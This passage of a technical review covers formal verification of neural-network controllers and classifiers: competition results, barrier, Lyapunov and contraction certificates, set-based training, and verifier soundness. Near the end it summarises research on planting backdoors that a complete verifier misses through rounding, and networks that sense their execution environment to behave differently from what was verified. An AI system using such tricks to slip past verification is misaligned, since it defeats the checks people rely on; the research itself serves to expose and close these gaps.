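| Single pendulum (2) | 2 × 25, imitation | 20 | Angle 0.175, speed 0.2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s (12 boxes) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" (4) | Size not given, imitation | 20 | 0.3 in each dimension | Undecided | 67 s (225 boxes) | 825 s (72 boxes) |
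| Double pendulum, "more robust" (4) | Size not given, imitation | 20 | 0.3 in each dimension | Refuted, 5.6 s | Refuted, 1.2 s | Refuted, 0.4 s |
| Airplane (12) | 3 × 100, imitation | 20 | 1 in six dimensions, the rest fixed | Refuted, 6.8 s | Refuted, 6.1 s | Refuted, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control (6) | 3 × 64, imitation | 30 | 0.01 in each dimension | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor (12) | 3 × 64, training not given | 50 | 0.8 in six dimensions, the rest fixed | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 boxes) | Undecided |
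| Spacecraft docking (4) | 2 × 256, reinforcement learning | 40 | Position 36, velocity 0.56 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard (4) | 2 × 64, reinforcement learning | 30 | Position 0.2, the rest fixed | 412 s | 135 s (640 boxes) | Not proved |
| Navigation, set-trained (4) | 2 × 64, set-based reinforcement learning | 30 | Position 0.2, the rest fixed | 2.3 s | 22 s (25 boxes) | 7.6 s |
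| CartPole (4) | Not given | 500 | Position and angle 0.2, speeds 0.1 | 227 s, smaller set only | Undecided | No result |

Most of these networks were trained to imitate an existing controller, which in several cases plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Only docking and navigation are known to involve reinforcement learning.

The initial sets are often tiny. The unicycle has to travel more than ten units to its target, but the proof covers only starting positions in a square 0.05 units wide.

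A long horizon does not always make verification difficult. All three tools proved the cruise control property over 50 steps within a few seconds. The double pendulum has only 20 steps, but CORA reached no result on it and JuliaReach took almost 14 minutes.

The names of the two double-pendulum controllers are misleading here. The "more robust" one failed a test with narrower limits, so the results don't show that it is worse.

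### Quadrotor, CartPole and docking

The quadrotor property requires the controller to bring the aircraft to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds without splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach split three dimensions into eight parts each and a fourth into two, giving 1,024 boxes, and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers shrank the initial set to a hundredth of its width in all six dimensions that vary, leaving a trillionth of its volume.

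CORA had failed on the quadrotor in the experiments by Akinwande and colleagues in the previous section. Those experiments used a discrete-time version of the problem, and in the competition CORA's own developers chose its settings. A tool's failure on one version of a problem is therefore weak evidence about what it can do.

In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. From the eighth second on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular speed must all stay within 0.001 of their targets. The enclosure must end up about a hundred times narrower than it began, which leaves almost no room for accumulated error. CORA proved the property for an initial set with 40 per cent of the specified width in each dimension, or 2.6 per cent of the volume. CROWN-Reach left the full problem undecided. Sasaki and colleagues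 suggest the high frequency of control steps is the cause.

In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The property covers 40 seconds, with the controller choosing one action per second. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but no tool has proved this for the full set of initial states. CORA's developers report that the enclosure grows rapidly over time. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of both velocity components in the initial set.

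Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. Another explanation is that some starts in the initial set are very close to the limit. At the set's closest corner, the limit is 0.403 and the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396, so an enclosure that is too large by 0.01 breaks the limit in the first second. Halving the velocities lowers the top speed to 0.198 and makes the margin almost 30 times as large. The next section returns to the docking problem, using certificate functions, which do not require a chain of enclosures.

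### VerticalCAS: a proof for some pilots

VerticalCAS, a system related to the ACAS Xu networks, advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The pilot can follow most advisories with any of three accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder at each of ten one-second steps, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses.

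None of the tools checked every possible sequence of the pilot's choices. Their developers assumed either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is already descending.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
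|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach produced the same eight results. JuliaReach checked only the middle acceleration, and its four results match theirs. Every check took less than half a second.

The refutations also apply to the full specification, because a single bad sequence of choices violates it. The proofs establish less than the specification requires. Even the two proofs for a descent of 19.5 feet per second do not cover a pilot who varies between the permitted accelerations. Accelerating towards the intruder is also not necessarily the worst choice over ten steps, since it may cause the network to issue a stronger warning earlier.

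However, we learn little about the networks from the refutations. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, even with the strongest climb acceleration that any advisory permits. No advice could therefore satisfy the specification, and the same is true for the faster descent. The specification also leaves out horizontal distance. All ten checks happen at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so a violation is not yet a near collision.

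The pendulum results from immrax also show that the verdict can depend on how the system is modelled. In immrax, the network adjusts its action continuously, while in the other three tools it holds each action for a twentieth of a second. The other three proved the single-pendulum property and immrax refuted it, but both results can be right because they concern different closed loops.

### Training a controller to keep its sets small

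The two navigation controllers, which steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal, have the same architecture and differ only in their training. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller, for which it had to split the initial set repeatedly, and 2.3 seconds for the one trained with set-based reinforcement learning. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2026) developed this training method from the supervised learning method in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025).

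The starting point is a standard algorithm with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the total future reward of an action in a given state. Training adjusts the actor so that the critic's estimate rises. The set-based version changes this as follows:

1. Replace each observed state by a small box of states around it, to represent sensor errors and other disturbances.
2. Pass the box through the actor as a zonotope, just as a verifier would. The result encloses every action the actor could choose for states in the box.
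3. Adjust the actor so that the action at the centre of this set earns a higher estimate from the critic, as in ordinary training.
4. At the same time, penalise the logarithm of the set's width, which pulls all the other actions towards the centre.

The penalty makes the controller less sensitive to small changes in the state and favours networks for which the verifier's approximations are tight. Both effects reduce the error that each control cycle adds or passes on. If the penalty is too strong, the controller hardly reacts to the state and stops correcting deviations, so reducing this error has to be balanced against keeping the controller responsive.

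Wendl and colleagues tested four tools on a standard and a set-trained navigation controller.

| Controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 s | 130 s | Not proved | Not proved |
| Set-trained | 2.0 s | 21 s | 4.5 s | 1,903 s |

The training used zonotopes, but its benefit carried over to tools that represent sets differently. Across several control tasks, the guarantees held under disturbances up to nine times as large for set-trained controllers as for the others.

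Wendl and colleagues also trained controllers on attacked inputs. These controllers performed well under the kind of attack used in training, but CORA could guarantee no better performance for them than for ordinary controllers. Training against individual bad inputs does not necessarily keep the whole set small.

The simpler variant of set-based training, which penalises only the actor's output, took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training. A variant that also passes sets through the critic took about four to five times as long as standard training. With small disturbances or none, the set-trained controllers can perform worse than standard ones, and one of them flew a simulated quadrotor to its goal more slowly. The finished controller still needs verification, because set-based training alone doesn't prove anything about how it will behave.

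### The size of the problems so far

The networks in the 2026 competition had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and all except VerticalCAS had at most six outputs. Sasaki and colleagues describe these architectures as fairly simple and note that verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. The difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between network and plant.

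*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on the same 12 problems. The four tools that returned in 2026 proved and refuted essentially the same properties, and the main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software.

Controllers for standard reinforcement learning benchmarks still cannot be verified this way. Wendl and colleagues also applied their training to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but existing verification tools do not support its dynamics, so the team could only attack the trained controller and measure how well it performed.

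Shen and Chou handle more dimensions, testing systems with up to 72. They compute enclosures while a robot plans its next movements, and also use them in training, with a penalty on large sets similar to the one in set-based reinforcement learning. But each enclosure covers only a limited planning horizon. For tasks such as pushing an object across a table, the plant model is itself a neural network trained on recorded movements, so the guarantee holds for the real object only as far as that model is correct within its stated error bounds.

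## Proving safety for all time with a certificate function

Unrolling and step-by-step enclosures cover only a finite number of steps. A certificate function removes this limit by reducing a question about whole runs to one about a single step. It is a function of the state, proposed together with a condition on how its value may change from one step to the next. If a verifier proves that this condition holds everywhere in a region the system cannot leave, then by induction it holds at every step. The query contains the controller only once, however long the system runs.

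### Barrier functions

A barrier function B separates the states the system can reach from the states it must avoid. If g(x) = f(x, π(x)) is the next state, B has to meet three conditions:

- *Safe start:* B(x) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state.
- *Separation:* B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- *No crossing:* if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(g(x)) ≥ 0.

The system starts where B is at least zero and no step takes it anywhere else, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

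A lot depends on the choice of function. The cart from the section on unrolling moves from x to −0.5x at each step, starts between 0 and 1, and must not pass the wall at 1. An obvious candidate is B(x) = 1 − x, which is negative exactly when the cart is past the wall. It meets the first two conditions but fails the third at x = −3, the unreachable state that k-induction excluded by looking at two steps together. A better function needs only one step:

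B(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This B is at least zero for positions between −1 and 1. From any of them, the cart's next position is between −0.5 and 0.5, where B is at least 0.5. The cart therefore never hits the wall. Since the controller, the plant and B are all piecewise linear, an exact solver can check the third condition by searching for an x with B(x) ≥ 0 and B(−0.5x) < 0.

The cart was safe even though 1 − x failed as a certificate. A counterexample to the no-crossing condition shows only that the chosen function does not prove safety. A counterexample to an unrolled query is much stronger evidence that the system is unsafe, because it is a complete run from a permitted start to an unsafe state.

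### Lyapunov functions and the trouble at the target

A barrier function shows that the system avoids certain states, but not that it reaches a target. To show that it does, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

Suppose a gentler controller moves the cart from x to 0.5x, and take V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The change in V over one step is

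V(0.5x) − V(x) = ReLU(0.5x) + ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The right-hand side is a small ReLU network with one input and four units, and the query is whether its output is negative for every x between −1 and 1. The output is −0.5x for positive x and 0.5x for negative x, so V decreases on both sides. At x = 0 the output is 0, because the cart is already at its target. A solver that checks for a strict decrease will correctly return x = 0 as a counterexample.

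Allowing an output of zero solves this for an exact solver, which only has to check the two cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. It doesn't help a verifier that splits the input box. On a box from −δ to δ, all four units are unstable, and their triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 0.5δ. Halving the box only halves the bound, so it never reaches zero.

The usual remedy is to treat a small region around the target separately:

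- For |x| between 0.01 and 1, V falls by at least 0.005 per step. The cart therefore comes within 0.01 of the target after at most 198 steps.
- For |x| up to 0.01, the next position is within 0.005 of the target, so the cart cannot leave this small region again.

Both claims hold with some margin, so splitting into boxes can prove them. Together they show that the cart gets close to the target and stays there. Proving convergence to the target itself requires another argument, typically about a linear approximation of the system near that point. The small tolerance that Li and colleagues allow in their Lyapunov query serves the same purpose.

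With more than one state variable, a decrease in V is not enough. Take V = x² + 100y² and suppose the verifier has checked the box in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 0.9) to (5, 0) lowers V from 81 to 25, but the new state is outside the box, where the verifier has checked nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore limit the guarantee to states in the box with V below some threshold ρ. For each of these states, the verifier must prove two things:

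- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed positive number
- g(x) is still in the box.

With κ = 0.1, for instance, V falls to about half a per cent of its initial value within 50 steps. The states that such a proof covers form a *region of attraction*, because every run that starts there converges to the target.

### One query for a whole region

The computation needed to check a certificate no longer depends on the horizon, but the query has to cover every state in the region, including many the system would never visit. As with splitting the initial set for an enclosure, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Zhou and colleagues needed 1.1 billion cases to check their quadrotor condition, even with their best clipping method.

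The verifier also has to bound a more complicated function than the controller alone. To bound V(g(x)), it has to pass bounds through the controller, then the plant, then the certificate. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) name the size of the certificate network and the number of state dimensions as the two main limits on verification.

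### Training the controller and the certificate together

Before anyone can verify a certificate, someone has to find it. According to *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), this generally requires expertise in the particular system. Many researchers now let a second neural network play the part of V or B and train it, often together with the controller:

1. Train the networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
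2. Search for further states where it fails.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training data and return to step 1.
4. When the search finds no more, run a sound verifier on the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, return to step 3.

This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which computer scientists first developed for writing programs automatically. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes its use for Lyapunov and barrier functions, including in the tool FOSSIL. Only step 4 provides a guarantee, and the loop may never finish, because retraining can break the condition at states where it used to hold.

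Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained controllers this way for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The final verification took 1.1 hours for a controller given the exact state. It took 8.9 hours for one that estimates the state from measurements, because the query must also cover the estimation errors.

Shi and colleagues, who report these times, blame the training method. Correcting individual counterexamples makes the condition true at those points, but it does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds in between, so the verifier has to split the region into very many pieces. Their own method, CT-BaB, trains on boxes instead of points:

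1. Divide the region into boxes and compute an upper bound, of the CROWN type, on the violation in each.
2. Adjust the controller and V to reduce these bounds. Ordinary gradient methods can do this because the bounds are differentiable.
3. Split every box whose bound is still positive, choosing the dimension that lowers the training loss most.
4. After training, pass the boxes to alpha-beta-CROWN as the starting point for the final proof.

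The two networks could satisfy the condition in a useless way, by making V so large that it is below ρ at hardly any state. The training loss therefore includes a term that favours a large region of attraction.

| What the quadrotor's controller knows | Verification after CEGIS | Verification after CT-BaB | Region of attraction with CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times as large |
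| Measurements only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times as large |

The gain in size is less dramatic than it looks if it refers to volume, because a six-dimensional region that is 1.6 times as wide in every direction has 16 times the volume. Verification is faster both because the networks are easier to verify and because the training boxes give the verifier a starting point.

When a sound proof takes too much computation, statistical methods are an alternative. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that treat the learned controller as a black box and run it from sampled states. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* derives a probabilistic guarantee for a certificate learned from data. These methods don't need to bound a network over a whole region, but like any random test, they can miss rare failures.

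### Certificates in the verification competition

Two of the query sets in the 2026 competition concern certificates. One, cersyve, comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) and covers control tasks with two to six state dimensions. For each task, the proposers joined the controller, the plant and a safety certificate into one network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Throughout a bounded state space, a verifier must prove that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety constraint, and that no step leads from a marked state to an unmarked one.

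Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT decided all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six. Alpha-beta-CROWN took less than three seconds per query. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, found all six counterexamples but did not prove any of the other six queries.

The six refutations apply to the certificates, so the controllers may still be safe. The proposers supplied two certificates per task, one from pre-training and one after fine-tuning. One would expect this even split between proofs and refutations if fine-tuning had repaired every faulty certificate, but the published results don't show which version each verdict is for.

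The other set, LSNC-ReLU, covers stability and has a network of only 275 parameters. It uses a CT-BaB controller for the planar quadrotor, which has six state dimensions. The equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the proposers trained a small ReLU network to approximate them. This makes the closed loop piecewise linear and suitable for an exact solver. However, a proof then applies to the approximation, and extends to the original equations only if someone bounds the difference between the two.

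Each of the 80 queries covers a randomly chosen ring, the set of states with V between c₁ and c₂. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 and refuted 12. No other tool proved any, although NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

A proof for one ring is weaker than a proof of stability. It shows that V decreases while the state is in the ring, but a state that has moved further in could jump back out unless the verifier has also checked the inner states. Rings are still useful in practice because they exclude the target, where the margin falls to zero.

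### Spacecraft docking

A certificate also avoids the growing enclosures that kept the tools in the closed-loop competition from proving the full docking property. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used certificates to prove that a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states.

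Such a proof combines the ideas behind barrier and Lyapunov functions. In a simple version, V is never negative, is at most 10 at every permitted start, and is above 10 at every unsafe state. Wherever V is at most 10 and the spacecraft has not docked, V must fall by at least 0.1 in the next step. The spacecraft then cannot reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise above 10. It also docks within about 100 steps, because V would otherwise become negative.

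A single function that does all this over a large area is hard to train and even harder to verify. Mandal and colleagues therefore used a sequence of certificates. One certificate can show that the spacecraft moves from a large region into a smaller one, where the next certificate applies. Each query then covers a simpler part of the problem. The result does not settle the competition's docking query, because a certificate is valid only for the controller and plant model in its proof.

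### Barrier and contraction certificates in continuous time

If the plant moves continuously, there is no next state to compare with the current one, so the condition applies to B's rate of change, which depends on the gradient of B. For a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so it is easy to compute. For this reason, branch-and-bound verification of barrier functions was limited to ReLU networks until Vertovec and colleagues extended it to other activation functions.

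The gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Vertovec and colleagues multiply these matrices one at a time and bound each product with linear functions, using the same inequalities for a product xy that alpha-beta-CROWN uses for nonlinear plants. They compute the bounds on small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and split any simplex where the bounds are too loose. The method verified larger networks than general-purpose logic solvers could handle.

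However, these are *control* barrier functions, which require only that some permitted action keeps the state in the safe set. A proof shows that a safe action always exists, but a trained controller may not choose it. Engineers can use the function in a safety filter that overrides the controller when necessary. The guarantee then applies to the controller and filter together.

Contraction certificates compare two runs of the system. For example, if two runs of the cart that moves from x to 0.5x start at 0.8 and 0.2, they are 0.6 apart, then 0.3, then 0.15. In continuous time, a system is contracting at rate c if the distance between any two runs shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. Contraction is useful for following a planned path because the path can be one of the two runs.

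In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller together with a second network that defines the distance, which may weigh directions differently in different places. For n state dimensions, the condition concerns an n × n matrix, and the verifier computes a range for each entry. Testing every combination of the ranges' endpoints would mean checking 2^(n²) matrices, or more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. An existing theorem reduces this to 2ⁿ matrices, or 1,024 for n = 10.

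How the condition is written also affects whether it can be proved. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which a quantity must not be positive. Interval arithmetic on the standard formula gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which includes positive values and so doesn't prove the condition. On their mathematically equivalent rearrangement, it gives −5 to 0, which is just enough to prove it.

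Using these techniques, they trained and verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes. That is four more state variables than in LSNC-ReLU, but the two results guarantee different things. The distance bound from the contraction condition applies only while both runs, and the shortest path between them, stay in the region the verifier checked. The condition does not require them to stay there, so a claim about all time needs a separate proof that they do.

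### Drug dosing with a hand-made certificate

Sometimes a certificate can be based on the physics of a system and needs no training. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. Every 12 hours it takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs, and outputs a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

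In the model, each dose makes the concentration rise to a peak and then fall, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. The next dose comes only after this peak, when the drug already in the blood is declining. The total can therefore never exceed the current concentration c plus the peak of the new dose. This gives a condition on a single decision:

c + p × dose ≤ limit,

where p is the peak that one unit of the drug causes. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8.

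The model's exponential curves affect this condition only through p, which is a fixed number for a given patient. The condition is therefore linear in the network's input and output, so Marabou can check it for every combination of inputs in the clinical range. Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove by induction on the number of doses that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit forever.

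The edge of the safe set caused similar trouble to the target of a Lyapunov function. Marabou could check only a strict version of the inequality, which no dose can satisfy when c is at the limit. Sirman and colleagues therefore used the strict version up to 99 per cent of the limit. Above that, they required the output to be so small that the system treats it as no dose.

The induction proof covers all patients, but p depends on how quickly a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, so Marabou has to repeat its check for each set of values. The model is also far from clinical practice. It treats the body as a single compartment and assumes that patients take the drug by mouth, whereas doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for serious infections because the gut hardly absorbs it. The total in the theorem counts only the doses that the controller gives, not any drug already in the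 blood. Sirman and colleagues also did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that never gave a meaningful dose would pass the safety check too.

This division of work keeps the plant out of the solver's query. Sirman and colleagues describe a related method, VerSAILLE, that starts from a control rule already proved safe in another proof assistant and checks that a network obeys it. Researchers have applied it to aircraft collision avoidance. Both methods depend on finding a rule for single decisions that is strong enough to imply safety and simple enough for a network verifier to check. The rule must be linear for Marabou to check it, and some systems have no linear rule strong enough to imply safety.

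## Whether a reported proof can be relied on

A controller can fail even after a solver reports it safe. The solver may have a bug, or the deployed network may round numbers in a way the solver did not model. The query may also describe the plant incorrectly or specify the wrong behaviour, and a better solver would not fix either error.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers heavily, so its results roughly show how often verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list each tool's penalised answers in the main track.

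| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 query sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
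| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 | |

These counts combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. A false proof is far more dangerous because it is harder to detect than an invalid counterexample, which can be exposed by running the network.

Most of the errors in the table are probably of the harmless kind. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since Agate earned credit for 254 proofs and no refutations. ACT correctly refuted 46 of the 47 false properties among the 186 in ACAS Xu, so at least two of its three penalties there must be for reporting violations of true properties. For many of the other penalties, the published totals are consistent with either kind of error.

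A clean record doesn't show that a tool is sound either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the largest and smallest, and answers "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound because the search may miss the true extremes. SobolBox still earned full points for 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu. On the image-generation networks, it was credited with nine proofs, one more than either alpha-beta-CROWN or Vibecheck.

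When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. They accept a reported proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no tool refutes earns as many points as a real one.

### Tests with known answers

The obvious remedy is to test verifiers on queries whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU provides 100 such queries, translated from logic formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, which corresponds to a violation, and half have none.

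Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 formulas correctly. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties were for formulas that have a solution. SuperSimple may have falsely reported proofs that no solution exists, but a gradient search could also have stopped at an input such as 0.999 when a valid counterexample needs exactly 1.

SAT ReLU is a weak test for false proofs. Eight tools found all 50 counterexamples, often within about a second. A verifier that finds a counterexample immediately never runs its code for proving the property, so a bug in that code goes undetected.

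SoundnessBench's hidden counterexamples are meant to get past this first search. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs by only a small margin, because attacks find large errors more easily. In two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly.

The test exposed false proofs by three established verifiers:

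- *Alpha-beta-CROWN*, when splitting units, "proved" ten false properties of two image networks.
- *NeuralSAT* made the same ten errors with the same kind of splitting.
- *Marabou*, in its 2023 version, "proved" 29 false properties of a tanh network and two vision transformers.

The bugs in the first two tools came from auto_LiRPA, a library both use to compute bounds. It mishandled average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its average. When neighbouring windows overlapped or had gaps between them, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect that the bug in their tool comes from its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause was still unknown when Zhou and colleagues reported it.

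No tool gave a false proof on ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which is reassuring for the small controllers in earlier sections. But agreement between verifiers can mislead, because two tools that call the same library are hardly independent checks. SuperSimple also uses the shared library, auto_LiRPA.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the SoundnessBench queries in the 2025 competition had counterexamples, so a developer could avoid false proofs on them by never reporting a proof. The 2026 set also includes properties that hold. Of its 60 queries, tools proved 14 and refuted 45, and one remained open. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose team proposed the set, found all 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so most of the counterexamples are no longer well hidden.

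Alpha-beta-CROWN's only penalty in the main track was for the open query. No tool produced a valid counterexample to that query, so the penalty was presumably for an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof. NeuralSAT's eight penalties were all for queries with a confirmed counterexample, so each could have been for either error.

### Two hundred proofs about vision transformers

One 2026 result, from ACT on 200 queries about two small vision transformers, is still in doubt. ACT reported that it had proved every property, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT received full marks because no tool refuted any of the properties.

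All 200 properties may well be true. The proposers had removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found a counterexample. They had also removed the images that a simple bound could verify, so the remaining queries should be hard to prove but not necessarily false. As a safeguard, ACT also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds.

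There is also reason for caution, because ACT did not lead on other difficult image networks. It proved 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. Another reason is that Marabou reported proving 100 per cent of the vision-transformer queries in 2023, and this result later turned out to be unsound.

ACT proved all 64 true properties of the distorted-digit classifiers, but the organisers penalised it on seven of the eight false ones. The published totals do not show whether the penalties were for false proofs, which would cast serious doubt on the transformer result, or for faulty counterexamples, which would have little bearing on it.

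The proposers warn that their filtering makes the set unsuitable for detecting unsound verifiers, because it leaves hardly any counterexamples that a tool could find. Running ACT on the two SoundnessBench transformers, which together have 20 planted counterexamples, would be a better test. A single false proof would show that ACT's method or code is unsound for such networks. Passing would not confirm the 200 proofs, but it would make them more credible. ACT did not enter the 2026 SoundnessBench set, which contains no transformers anyway.

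### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the deployed network. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds after almost every operation. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of operations then changes the answer:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
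- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues chose weights of very different sizes, so that rounding inside the solver hid part of the network's behaviour. This let them add a backdoor to an existing classifier. A chosen input pattern made the network give a wrong answer, but the verifier still reported the network as robust. Changing the weights by a tiny random amount defeated this particular attack.

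Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an exact verifier's robustness proof can fail even for a trained network that nobody has tampered with. They looked for images on which the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched near the edge of the permitted changes for a version that the network's actual software misclassifies. They also designed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

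If a verifier always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, its computed range is sure to contain the exact real-number output despite rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness only for CPU computations, and in 2026 the tool competed on a machine with a GPU.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even this does not cover the deployed network. In the example above, a verifier that starts by cancelling the large numbers computes a range from 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers, but deployed software that adds in the other order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of operations, and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that covering all the ways a network might run needs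 much more computation, since parallel hardware may not add numbers in the same order each time.

These networks and inputs were made to expose the gap. In an ordinary small controller, rounding errors are usually tiny, and an error near one millionth is unlikely to break a property that holds with a margin of 0.01. An engineer can bound the rounding error on the intended hardware and use the solver to prove the property with at least that much margin. This approach is weak for properties with no margin to spare, such as the decrease of a Lyapunov function close to its target.

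The competition had the same problem with counterexamples. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the 2025 results twice, with and without a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

A tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. In the two-unit example, y never exceeds 2 when x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. If a counterexample may exceed the input limits by 0.0001, then x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.0002, which would count as a counterexample to a true property.

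In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran each reported counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and counted it as fully valid only if the output violated the property exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the machine.

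### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A solver takes the input set, the plant equations and the required condition as given. It can prove what follows from them, but it cannot detect errors in them, however long it runs, because it has nothing to compare them with.

A small mistake in a query can make a proof unreliable. If someone enters a lower limit of 5 and an upper limit of 3 for the same input, the input set is empty and every property holds for it. Another mistake is easy to make in the competition's file format, because a query describes the violation rather than the desired behaviour. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, an engineer has to write y > 2.5. If they wrote y ≤ 2.5 instead, they would get a "proof" for a network whose output is always above 2.5.

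Until recently, tools could disagree about what a file meant, because the first version of the format had no precise grammar and every team wrote its own reader, with subtle differences. The 2026 version fixes a file's meaning with a formal grammar and strict types, but an engineer can still specify the wrong property.

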